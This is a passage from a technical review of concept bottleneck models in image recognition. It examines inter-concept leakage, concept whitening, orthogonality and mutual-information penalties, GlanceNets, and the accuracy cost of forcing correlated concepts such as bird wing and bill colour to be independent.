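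Full statistical independence has further benefits. If Ĉᵢ and Ĉⱼ are independent and Ĉⱼ determines its concept Cⱼ, then Ĉᵢ contains no information about Cⱼ, so there is no inter-concept leakage between them. A user can also correct one score without reconsidering the others. However, independence does not prevent concept-task leakage. In the dataset of crows and ravens, all the scores can be independent even if the score for "black wings" encodes the species in its decimals, as long as the other scores contain no information about the species.

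Methods described as making concepts independent or disentangled enforce different properties. Some remove correlation, which is only the linear part of a statistical relation. Others make certain vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Only a few aim for full independence.

### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, built decorrelation into a layer of the network to give each concept its own axis and concentrate the signal for that concept there. Earlier methods searched a trained network for the direction that represents a concept. But all images may lie in one long cloud far from the origin of the network's internal space. The directions from the origin to the "airplane" images and to the "bed" images then nearly coincide, even if the two concepts have nothing in common.

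Their layer replaces batch normalisation, a common layer that gives each unit a mean of zero and a variance of one.

1. Let z be the d values that the network computes for an image, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ across the data. The layer computes W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The results have a variance of one and no correlation with each other.
2. Rotating the result preserves both properties, so the layer is free to choose a rotation. It picks the one that gives the images showing concept j the highest possible average on axis j, summed over all concepts.
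3. Training alternates between two goals. Most steps improve the label predictions, and every twentieth batch is followed by a step that improves the rotation.

The concept examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, and took their concepts from cropped pictures of objects in another collection. They replaced one layer of an existing network and trained it for one more pass over the data, which changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.05 in the modified network, compared with about 0.74 in both an ordinary network and one with an extra loss for classifying the concepts. A network can therefore recognise concepts well even when its representations of them are similar.

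Chen and colleagues measured how much a concept matters for a class by shuffling the values on its axis among the images and dividing the new loss by the old one. Shuffling "airplane" made "airfield" harder to recognise but had almost no effect on "bedroom". This test is easiest to interpret when the axes are independent, because otherwise shuffling creates combinations of values that never occur in real images.

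Whitening preserves all the information that enters the layer, because W and the rotation are both invertible and the original values can be recovered exactly from the whitened ones. This includes any information about the label, which often leaves the layer on an axis with no assigned concept.

An axis also may not represent the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues whitened an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and a picture of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. In a later layer, the same picture ranked higher on the "bed" axis.

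Chen and colleagues concede that complete decorrelation may be too strong for some tasks, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" are highly correlated in practice. They suggest sorting concepts into general topics and removing correlation only between topics. This would still require the topics to be uncorrelated.

### Testing whitened concepts for leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening on handwritten digits from 1 to 6, with a network that predicted whether a digit was below 4. They assigned one axis to "is a 1" and another to "is a 2", and left six axes free to capture the missing concept "is a 3". In most training runs, the network learned only one of the two assigned concepts well, so Mahinpei and colleagues examined a run in which both axes had an AUC above 0.9. That run passed the checks Chen and colleagues had used, including low correlation between the axes.

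They then trained a second, small network to predict the concepts from the output of a single axis. It predicted any of the three concepts from any axis with more than 95% accuracy. Each digit makes up about a sixth of the images, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. Knowing the true value of one concept would not help predict another more accurately than that, so the axes contained information beyond their own concepts.

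This is partly because an axis in an image network is a grid of values, one for each region of the picture. The purity checks reduce this grid to a single number, while the second network received the full grid. The result is therefore less damaging for the network in the experiment, where only pooling and one linear layer came after the whitened layer, so the label prediction also used one number per axis. If the whitened layer came earlier, the later layers would receive the full grids.

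The weights of that linear layer were also misleading. The "is a 1" axis had a weight of 0.874 and the "is a 2" axis had a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the label. Someone who read each weight alone, as decorrelation is supposed to allow, would conclude that the model hardly used "is a 2".

Mahinpei and colleagues also point out that uncorrelated values can have high mutual information. This problem remains even when each axis is a single number.

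### Zero correlation with complete leakage

Suppose that half of the birds in a dataset have black wings, half have a black bill, and the two concepts agree for 90% of them. Each concept has a score whose sign shows whether that concept is present, and whose size is 1 when the two concepts agree and 3 when they differ.

| Black wings | Black bill | Share of birds | Wing score | Bill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
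| Yes | Yes | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | 45% | −1 | −1 |
| Yes | No | 5% | 3 | −3 |
| No | Yes | 5% | −3 | 3 |

Both scores average zero, so their covariance is the average of their product:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

The correlation is therefore exactly zero, but the wing score alone reveals both concepts. A score of 1 means black wings and a black bill, while a score of 3 means black wings and a bill of another colour. The true wing colour provides 0.53 bits of information about the bill, whereas the wing score provides the full 1 bit needed to determine the bill concept. The 0.47-bit difference is inter-concept leakage, and the bill score leaks the same amount about the wings.

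Clean scores would fail the same test. If each score were 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", neither would leak anything, but their correlation would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A method that penalises correlation would penalise the clean scores more than the leaking ones.

Concept whitening can even create this leakage. If A is the clean wing score and B is the clean bill score, the scores in the table are 2A − B and 2B − A. If a layer contained exactly A and B, two perfect concept detectors, the form of whitening that Chen and colleagues use would mix them into these two scores, multiplied by about 0.75. The rotation step would leave the mixed scores unchanged, because any other rotation lowers the average that the step is designed to maximise.

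The same conflict arises for any pair of correlated yes/no concepts. A score that depends only on its own concept has one value for "yes" and another for "no". If the gaps between these values are aᵢ and aⱼ, then

Cov(Ĉᵢ, Ĉⱼ) = aᵢ · aⱼ · Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

When concepts are correlated, their scores can be uncorrelated only if one score is constant, and therefore useless, or at least one depends on something other than its own concept.

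### Orthogonality losses

The effect of an orthogonality loss depends on which vectors it compares. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) uses one in a network that discovers concepts without labels. Several concepts that mattered for the same class had tended to capture the same thing. To make different concepts rely on different features, the loss pushes the weight vectors that produce the concept scores to be orthogonal. The measured benefit was a slight improvement in a perceptual similarity score.

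Orthogonal weights do not even guarantee uncorrelated scores. If h is the vector of features and Σ is its covariance matrix, the scores wᵢ·h and wⱼ·h have covariance wᵢᵀΣwⱼ. For example, suppose two features are almost always equal, and one concept uses only the first while another uses only the second. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but their scores are nearly identical.

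Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, compare images instead of weights. Their concept orthogonal loss applies to the feature vector that the network computes for each image just before it predicts the concepts. For every concept, the loss considers pairs of images in a training batch:

L = (1 − d₁) + λ · |d₂|

Here d₁ is the cosine similarity of pairs with the same concept value, and d₂ is the cosine similarity of pairs with different values. The loss pushes d₁ towards 1 and d₂ towards 0, and λ sets the balance between them.

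The loss never compares one concept's score with another's, although Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou present it as a way to separate concepts. Each image has a single feature vector for all its concepts. A crow and a male blackbird, for example, both have black wings but differ in bill colour, so the loss pulls their vectors together for wing colour and apart for bill colour.

On CUB, adding the loss to a jointly trained CBM raised concept accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4%, but an independently trained model reached 96.6% without it. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge that they judged leakage only by accuracy, which is weak evidence, and they leave open which concepts should be made orthogonal.

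They did test for leakage more directly, using a model of their own with a second output that predicts the label from the same features used to predict the concepts. Training this output also pushes those features to encode label information. Converting the concept scores to yes or no at test time lowered label accuracy on CUB from 83.6% to 83.0% without the orthogonal loss, and from 84.1% to 84.0% with it. The label predictor apparently made little use of the exact scores in either case. The difference between the two drops is within the margins of error, so the test does not show that the orthogonal loss reduced leakage.

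### Minimising mutual information

Mutual information also captures non-linear relations that correlation misses, so Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising it between all units of the bottleneck, including those with no assigned concept, but only "if we believe the concepts to be independent".

The condition is necessary. If each score determines its own concept, two scores must share at least as much information as the concepts do:

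I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) ≥ I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

For the birds whose wings and bills agree 90% of the time, the minimum shared information is 0.53 bits. A penalty that pushes it lower must make the scores less accurate.

Mahinpei and colleagues add that even when the concepts are independent, each unit can still encode several of them. Suppose an object's size and brightness are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of one. Their sum and difference are also independent, so two units could represent these and satisfy the penalty perfectly, although neither unit would represent size or brightness alone. Independence does not determine which variables the units represent, so the model still needs concept labels.

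### Separating a side channel from the concepts

The same tools can keep a side channel from duplicating the named concepts, which could let the label predictor ignore them. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, called the side channel a residual and compared three ways to remove its overlap with the concepts. During training, they gave the label predictor the true concepts and let the label loss change the residual but not the concept scores, so the loss could not add information to those scores.

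Their whitening method decorrelates all concept and residual values in each batch, including the concepts from one another. A second method penalizes the squared covariances between concepts and residual units. The published formula omits the covariance between each concept and the residual unit with the same index, although these covariances measure overlap just as the others do. If the code follows the formula, it does not penalize some of the overlap.

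The third method minimises an estimate of mutual information. An additional network q learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and the penalty is

E[log q(r|c)] over real pairs − E[log q(r|c)] over shuffled pairs

In a real pair, c and r come from the same image, while in a shuffled pair they come from different images. If the concepts help predict the residual, the real pairs score higher and the penalty is positive. The penalty can detect non-linear relations, but only those that q learns.

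Zabounidis and colleagues tested the results by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, and then with those of a randomly chosen image. If the label predictor relies on the concepts, random ones should greatly reduce its accuracy. The table shows label accuracy on CUB and on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The concepts for CIFAR-100 were 20 broader categories, each containing five classes.

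| Treatment of the residual | CUB, predicted concepts | CUB, true | CUB, random | CIFAR-100, predicted concepts | CIFAR-100, true | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| Untreated | 79% | 93% | 75% | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 60% | 73% | 59% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 60% | 68% | 59% |
| Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 60% | 83% | 8% |

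With an untreated residual, the CUB model was almost as accurate with random concepts as with its own predictions, so it hardly used the concepts. Whitening and mutual-information minimisation both reached 96% accuracy with correct concepts, but their accuracy differed greatly with random ones. Even the lowest accuracy with random concepts, 19%, was far above the 2% of a model without a residual, so some overlap between the residual and the concepts remained.

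CIFAR-100 is a favourable case for independence. Each category has five equally common classes, and the residual only needs to encode which of them is present. The information missing from the concepts can therefore be independent of them, and minimising mutual information did not lower the model's ordinary accuracy.

On the knee X-rays, accuracy with random concepts was similar after whitening (38%) and mutual-information minimisation (40%), and close to the 39% of the model without a residual. In a third test, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the residual with a random one. Accuracy fell from 71% to 56% after whitening, but only from 67% to 66% after mutual-information minimisation. The whitened model therefore still depended on its residual, and they think this is why it was less accurate with the true concepts, at 90% against 94%. They also report that mutual information generally predicts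 accuracy with true concepts better than correlation does, except for small residuals. On CUB, however, correlation was the better predictor for five of the seven residual sizes.

An independent residual can also have an awkward meaning. Suppose that "black bill" is missing from the concept list and agrees with "black wings" for 90% of the birds, as in the earlier example. The residual cannot encode bill colour, because bill colour is correlated with wing colour. It can encode whether the bill matches the wings, which is independent of wing colour here and lets the label predictor infer bill colour. But if the residual encodes a match and a user corrects "black wings" from "no" to "yes", the inferred bill colour also changes from not black to black.

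### GlanceNets

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, try to separate concepts by modelling how images are generated. They assume that each image is generated from underlying factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, and that people understand some of these factors. A learned unit is aligned with a factor if it responds only to that factor, a property called disentanglement, and if it always rises or always falls as the factor increases.

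A GlanceNet is based on a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution over a vector z of internal values, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a sample of z. GlanceNets divide the latents into two groups. The concept latents, z_J, go to both the decoder and a linear label predictor. The others, which Marconato and colleagues call opaque, go only to the decoder. The model can store details such as the background in the opaque latents without creating a side channel to the label.

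For each training image, the model maximises the average over samples of z of

log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_J) − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y) ) − γ · Ω(z, g)

The first two terms reward an accurate reconstruction and a correct label. The third penalises the encoder's distribution q(z|x) for differing from the prior p(z|y), which has one Gaussian for each class. The last term compares the concept latents with the annotated factor values g and applies only to images that have these annotations. Marconato and colleagues include it because earlier work had shown that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

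**Where independence enters.** The usual prior for a variational autoencoder is a single Gaussian without correlations, under which all latents are independent across the data. The prior of a GlanceNet is less strict. Even if each class has a Gaussian without correlations, the classes can have different means, and then

Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = Cov( μᵢ(Y), μⱼ(Y) )

where μᵢ(Y) is the mean of latent i for class Y. This can be far from zero. In an experiment with handwritten 4s and 5s, the latents for the two digits fell along a diagonal, as they should for concepts that exclude each other. Such a prior asks for independence only within each class. This can still be wrong, since male blackbirds are black with a yellow bill while females are brown with a darker bill.

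Marconato and colleagues assume that the interpretable factors in GlanceNets are disentangled from one another, and they list this assumption as a limitation. They mean that no factor causes another, though factors with a shared cause can still be statistically dependent. Fokkema and colleagues attribute a stronger assumption to GlanceNets, that the factors are independent in the dataset. Marconato and colleagues say that GlanceNets also works in practice when their own assumption fails, and their 2023 framework explicitly allows some dependence.

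One variant does push for full independence by adding a penalty on total correlation, KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zᵢ) ), which is zero exactly when all latents are independent. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Marconato and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 10 when only some of the images had concept labels. With labels for every image, a weight of 0.5 worked better. Encouraging independence may help compensate for missing labels but hurt once they are available.

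To measure alignment, they fitted a linear model that predicts the factors from the latents and checked how widely its weights were spread. Alignment is highest when each latent helps to predict only one factor. GlanceNets scored higher than CBMs in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar label accuracy. Two of the three datasets consist of generated images covering every combination of the factors, so the factors are independent by construction. On those datasets, GlanceNets led by between about 8 and 15 percentage points. On CelebA, where attributes such as "bald" and "male" are clearly dependent, they led by almost 8 points with full concept labels, but the lead disappeared when few images had concept labels.

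**Rejecting unfamiliar images.** Marconato and colleagues treat leakage as a problem of data that changes after training. Some factors vary in the training data while others stay fixed. A model leaks if, once the fixed factors begin to vary, its concepts help to predict a label that depends on them. They address this with open-set recognition, which detects inputs unlike the training data. A GlanceNet rejects an image if the image's latents lie too far from the mean of every class, or if the decoder reconstructs the image poorly. Each threshold accepts 95% of the training images, so at least 90% pass both.

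In the first leakage experiment, the models learned the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" from images of those two digits only. A linear classifier then used the two concept latents to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Marconato and colleagues measured leakage as 2 · |accuracy − 0.5|, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect prediction. Leakage was about 28% for a CBM, 30% for a GlanceNet without the rejection step and 2% for a full GlanceNet.

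The full model rejected about 85% of the test images and gave them random labels. This alone explains most of the improvement, and the latents themselves had not become much purer. If the remaining 15% leaked as much as the whole set did without rejection, the overall figure would be 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%.

Marconato and colleagues present the experiment as a replication of the digit test by Mahinpei and colleagues, but they reverse the training data. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images. In that setting, the test images resemble the training images, so a GlanceNet would be unlikely to reject them and the leakage could remain.

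The second experiment used dSprites, a set of generated black-and-white shapes. During training, the shape, size and rotation varied while the position stayed almost fixed near the centre. The test label depended only on position, which is independent of the three learned factors. Leakage was 80% for the CBM and 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection. It was negligible for the full GlanceNet, which rejected almost every image.

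This result conflicts with their own claim that leakage requires the fixed and varying factors to be statistically dependent. A more likely cause is that the encoder was trained only on centred shapes, so it had not learned to keep the latents for shape, size and rotation constant when the position changed.

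## Why real concepts are rarely independent

A program generated the dSprites images, drawing every shape in every size and position. Bird photographs and medical scans are not generated this way, and the concepts in them depend on one another for several reasons. Only some of these reasons still apply when a model moves to new data.

### Where dependence comes from

Some concepts are logically dependent. A bird with black wings has some dark plumage, so "black wings" entails "dark plumage" in any dataset. Concepts can also exclude each other by definition, as "small" and "medium-sized" do.

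Other concepts share a cause. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far it has spread. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two are correlated, presumably because the same biology drives both. But doctors define them separately and need to assess each correctly to plan treatment, so a grade score that partly reflects the stage could be unsafe.

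One concept can also affect another directly. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) gives an example from chest X-rays, where patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. This is probably because illness leads to treatment, so the correlation would change in a hospital with different treatment practices.

Finally, concepts can be dependent because of how people gathered the data. The Swiss cows of Fokkema and colleagues appear with mountains because of where the photographers were. Gaps in a dataset can also create dependence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit dataset that contains cherries but no strawberries, where "red fruit" and "circular fruit" can become perfectly correlated.

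A model should keep logical relations between concepts in every setting and drop relations that come only from how the data were gathered. Causal relations are harder to judge, because they hold only while the cause keeps varying in the same way. For example, suppose half of all tumours are of an aggressive type. Of these, 95% are high grade and 95% are late stage, compared with 5% for each among other tumours, and grade and stage are independent once we know the type. Grade and stage then agree for about 90% of tumours. In a clinic that treats only the aggressive type, grade and stage would be independent, although the biology is the same.

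A correlation alone is not enough to identify its source. A photographer who takes 90% of cow pictures in the mountains and 90% of the other pictures on flat land produces nearly the same table of counts as in the tumour example. When one concept entails another, as black wings entail dark plumage, one cell of the table is empty, but the missing strawberries also leave a cell empty. Telling these cases apart requires data from another setting or knowledge of how the concepts and the dataset came about.

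### Correlations between the CUB concepts

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) calculated correlations between the 112 concept labels that Koh and colleagues selected from CUB. The five strongest positive correlations were all between colours of neighbouring or overlapping body parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly. The strongest negative correlations included mutually exclusive pairs, such as "small" and "medium-sized". The table shows how many pairs fell into each correlation range in their main analysis.

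| Correlation | Pairs of CUB concepts |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.6 | 1 |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | 268 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 4,011 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 696 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 119 |

Nearly four fifths of these pairs are only weakly correlated. However, the 119 pairs in the last row correlate at 0.6 or more, so on average each concept is correlated this strongly with about two others. The concepts that matter most for the label may also be more closely related than most. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) described the ten CUB concepts most informative about the species as highly correlated.

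The table probably understates the dependence. It covers only 5,095 of the 6,216 pairs that 112 concepts form. For a second dataset, of German traffic signs, Heidemann and colleagues kept a pair only if some images had both concepts, some had neither, and some had each concept without the other. If they used the same rule for CUB, they removed every pair in which one concept entails or excludes the other.

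Annotation also contributes to the dependence. With one set of concept labels per species, the 200 species can have at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible combinations.

The traffic sign concepts depend on each other by convention, rather than by logic or nature. In Germany, an octagonal shape and the word "stop" always go together, whereas stop signs in Japan are triangular.

### Learning one concept from another

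Heidemann and colleagues tested whether encoders predict one concept by recognising another. They compared an encoder's accuracy on images where two concepts agree with its accuracy on images where they differ. An encoder that recognises each concept separately should do about equally well on both. On CUB, the gap in accuracy was largest for pairs of concepts with correlations close to 1 or −1. When the researchers edited the bill out of a bird photograph, the encoder still predicted three properties of the bill with high confidence. It still predicted two of them after they removed the whole head.

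For a more controlled test, they generated images containing two to four solid shapes. Each concept was whether one of six shapes was present. They varied the correlation between the torus and the icosphere, a ball made of flat triangles, and tested the encoder on images where the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and dropped at lower correlations when there was less training data.

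They then trained models on datasets in which two shapes always appeared together or not at all, and again tested them on uncorrelated images. The table shows results for four of the 15 pairs.

| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and sphere | 99.3% | 43.3% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
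| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

The two concepts in each pair had identical labels in training, so the encoder could not learn from the data which shape each label referred to. It learned the torus, probably because a torus is easy to recognise, and used it for both concepts. With cubes and spheres, it learned neither properly.

A test set with the same correlations as the training data would not reveal the problem. Heidemann and colleagues examined a model trained on half of the training data, with a correlation of 0.89 between torus and icosphere. Its accuracy looked fine on test images with the same correlation, but it had trouble recognising the icosphere in images where the two shapes were uncorrelated.

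*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tests whether an encoder uses the part of the image that shows the concept. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the concept score changes when either that part or an unrelated part is covered. On CUB, covering the relevant part changed the score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could still predict the tail's colour from the body or head when the tail was hidden. The gap was larger on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, where the changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

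The study also presents a theorem about why this is possible. Suppose the encoder knows some concepts perfectly, and s of their values each serve as a clue to another concept. Each clue is right with a probability of at least 1 − α and occurs in at least a share β of the images. According to the theorem, the encoder can predict the other concept from the clues alone, with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

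The second term is meant to cover images without any clue, but it requires the clues to occur independently, which the theorem does not state as a condition. If three clues always occur together, in half of the images, the other half have no clue, but the formula allows for only an eighth. It is still true that an encoder can be accurate on a concept without detecting the concept itself.

Encoders can use the wrong part of an image even when concepts are independent. In another experiment, each image had several positions, each containing a triangle or a square chosen independently. All the encoders reached perfect accuracy, yet adversarial changes outside a concept's region could shift its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. This test is severe because such changes can produce images unlike any real data. When the researchers covered parts of the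 image instead, the deepest ordinary CBM mostly used the right region. Its scores changed by 0.50 when they covered the right shape and by 0.05 when they covered another.

The study recommends newer variants such as concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Adversarial changes affected these models less, with an average shift of 0.72 compared with 1.00. But covering the wrong shape changed their scores almost as much as covering the right one (0.36 compared with 0.38). On CUB, covering either the relevant part of the bird or an irrelevant part had little effect, which suggests that the models did not need the relevant part.

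### Relations that models fail to learn

Raman and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which models miss relations that do exist. They used a dataset of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour, and checked whether the vectors for a digit and its colour were closest to each other. The check failed for 13% of the concepts in concept embedding models, though the result varied widely between runs. It never failed for concept directions fitted inside an ordinary trained network.

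Whether this counts as a failure depends on where the relation comes from. The relation between digit and colour exists only because someone built the dataset that way, and a model that ignored it would do better on digits in other colours.

Known relations between concepts can help when users correct concepts. In another experiment, Raman and colleagues simulated a user who corrected some concepts, and an algorithm set each remaining one to the average value of the corrected concepts most closely related to it. When they judged relatedness by how often concepts occur together in the training labels, label accuracy on CUB improved if the user had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concepts. Using the models' own concept vectors instead lowered accuracy by up to 10%. The improvement depends on the concepts occurring together as often in the new data as in the training data.

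### Disentanglement methods on correlated data

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to see how disentanglement methods handle factors that vary together. Most were variational autoencoders of six kinds, trained without labels on generated images in which one pair of factors was correlated. The researchers scored how hard it was to separate two factors in the latents, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

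On Shapes3D, the score for an object's size and the viewing angle was 0.38 when the correlation between them was strongest, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. The score fell to 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets with reported scores, at 0.17 against 0.13 on dSprites and 0.20 against 0.16 on MPI3D.

A theoretical result in the same paper explains why training encourages entanglement. If a model's prior treats all latents as independent but the true factors are dependent, the model can match the distribution of the training data only if its latents mix the factors.

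Foot length and body height, for example, are correlated. If a model represents them with two independent latents, it will generate many tall people with tiny feet. The training data contain almost no such people, so the model fits the data badly. It can fit better with one latent for overall size and another for how large the feet are relative to the body. These two can be independent, but neither is one of the intended concepts.

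CBMs differ from most of these models because they train on concept labels, and labels did help. With only 100 labels, Träuble and colleagues corrected the two entangled latents after training, reducing the score on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor also helped, often separating the factors perfectly even when they were strongly correlated. Both methods add information about what the factors are, which an assumption of independence does not provide.

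### The accuracy cost of forced independence

Forcing concept predictions to be independent lowers accuracy, and the loss is easy to calculate for two yes/no concepts, such as "black wings" and "black bill". Suppose each is present in half of the birds and the two agree for 90% of all birds, which means they share about 0.53 bits of information, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that the prediction for wings is always correct, and the prediction for bills must be statistically independent of it.

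1. The wing prediction equals the true wing colour, so the bill prediction must be independent of the true wing colour. It must therefore be "yes" equally often for birds with and without black wings. Call this share q.
2. Among birds with black wings, 90% have a black bill. If the prediction is "yes" for a share q of them, at least a share |q − 0.9| of the predictions must be wrong.
3. Among the other birds, 10% have a black bill, so at least a share |q − 0.1| must be wrong.
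4. Each group makes up half of the birds, so the overall error is at least ½(|q − 0.9| + |q − 0.1|). The two distances add up to at least 0.8 for any q, which gives an error of at least 40%.

The bill prediction can therefore be right for at most 60% of the birds, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the concepts agree for a share a of the birds, with a at least one half, the same steps give

highest possible accuracy = 1 − ½(2a − 1) = 1.5 − a

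Requiring concept predictions to be independent does not reduce accuracy when the concepts are unrelated (a = 0.5), but when two concepts always agree (a = 1), the second prediction can do no better than chance.

An encoder can reach the 60% limit, but only by making mistakes it could avoid. Out of 100 birds with black wings, 90 have a black bill. The encoder would have to predict a black bill for 50 of those 90 and not for the other 40, even when the bill is clearly visible. If mistakes are allowed on both concepts and the two predictions are equally accurate, each can be at most about 83% accurate while they remain independent.

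For less common concepts, the overall cost can look small. Let m be the share of birds with the rarer value of the first concept. Let b₁ be the share with a black bill among birds that have the first concept, and b₀ the share among the rest. The limit is then

1 − m · |b₁ − b₀|

If only 5% of the birds have black wings, and b₁ and b₀ are still 90% and 10%, accuracy on bills can reach 96%. But the bill prediction would then be wrong for 80% of the birds with black wings and none of the others.

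These limits apply to yes/no predictions that are exactly independent. A penalty with a modest weight reduces accuracy less than exact independence would, but it leaves some dependence between the predictions.

### When independence is still a reasonable aim

People who favour independent representations can accept that real concepts are correlated and still argue that a model should not copy the correlations in its training data. Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for separating factors that are correlated in training. The correlation may change in new data. Users may want to vary one factor alone, for example to imagine someone's feet growing while their height stays the same. And when a model informs decisions about people, a protected attribute such as sex should not affect the result through factors correlated with it.

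*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) supports the second reason. In CelebA, some concepts often occur together in images of men, so their directions inside a network become entangled. The paper's method adjusts these directions to be orthogonal while still pointing to the right concepts, which made it possible to insert one concept into an image without the others.

This reply succeeds if the training data contain enough information to tell the concepts apart, and if the concepts either will be independent in use or may change unpredictably in how they relate. It does not justify penalizing dependence between the predictors on the training data. Two exact predictors are only as dependent as the concepts are in the data they are applied to, so they already become independent when the concepts do. A penalty calculated on the correlated training data would make them less accurate.

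The training data must still include every combination of concept values, though some can be rare. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) proposes this weaker assumption in place of independence. A dataset in which wing and bill color agree for 90% of birds meets it, but a dataset of only crows and great egrets does not, because it has no bird with black wings and a yellow bill.

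If the rare combinations exist, they can be given more weight during training. Heidemann and colleagues increased the loss for images that contained only one of two correlated shapes. Such images make up about 3% of a balanced dataset at a correlation of 0.94, and there are none at a correlation of 1. Accuracy on the icosphere rose from 71.9% to 80.6%, and in a similar dataset, accuracy on the cube rose from 75.6% to 83.2%. The best weights were 14 and 18, below the weight of about 32 needed for the rare images to count as much as the others.

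Collecting more varied data also helps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, encoders trained on more combinations of concepts gave more consistent scores to images with the same concept value.

How easily a concept can be seen has little to do with whether it varies independently of the others. This weakens another defence of the assumption, that it may hold if the concepts are chosen well. Sinha and Zhang consider independence plausible for concepts that are easy to identify visually, such as colours, and less plausible for more semantic ones, in which they include shape. The CUB data contradict this, since the five strongest positive correlations were all between colours.

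The defence works when someone controls how the data are produced, as in generated images or an experiment that tests every combination. Careful definitions can also remove some of the logical dependence between concepts. For example, a single concept "size" with several values can replace "small", "medium-sized" and "large", which exclude one another.

Dropping one of two correlated concepts is riskier because it can make the concept set incomplete. It would also leave a doctor who needs both grade and stage without one of them.

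### Allowing the dependence of the true concepts

A better target allows only the dependence that the true concepts have. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) expresses this as conditional independence. Two representations may be related, but they should be independent once we know the true value of either concept. This removes shared information that would be unreliable if the correlation changed, and keeps the dependence that the true correlation requires. Exact predictions for wings and bills meet this condition and still agree for 90% of the birds, so the target doesn't force the encoder to make mistakes.

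A weaker version compares only amounts of information, as Parisini and colleagues do when they measure inter-concept leakage. The impurity scores of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues are based on a similar idea. They trained two CBMs with almost identical accuracy on a toy dataset with three independent concepts, so any dependence between the concept scores is excess. One model's concept scores had correlations of at most 0.04, while the other's, which were unbounded logits, had correlations between 0.18 and 0.38.

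Both versions take the training data as their reference, including any correlation that comes from how people gathered the data. Suppose "cow" and "mountains" are each present in half of the pictures, and are either both present or both absent in 90% of them. On a random quarter of the pictures, an encoder predicts "cow" exactly when there are mountains. On the rest, it bases its prediction on the animal and makes random errors about 4% of the time. Its predictions then match the presence of mountains in 90% of the pictures, just as the true concept does, so comparing the amounts finds no excess. Yet its accuracy on cows would fall from 94% to 84% in a region where cows are equally common on flat land and in the mountains.

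The conditional version would detect this encoder, because its predictions depend on the mountains even when every picture contains a cow. But if every cow in the training data stands in the mountains and every other picture shows flat land, an encoder that detects only mountains passes this test too. Correcting the encoder would require pictures of cows on flat land or of mountains without cows.

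## Modelling the dependence between concepts

In the earlier example of a blurred photograph, the bird is equally likely to have both black wings and a black bill or to have neither. An encoder that predicts each concept separately outputs 0.5 for both, which gives all four combinations the same probability.

| Black wings | Black bill | True probability | Product of the encoder's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
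| Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 50% | 25% |

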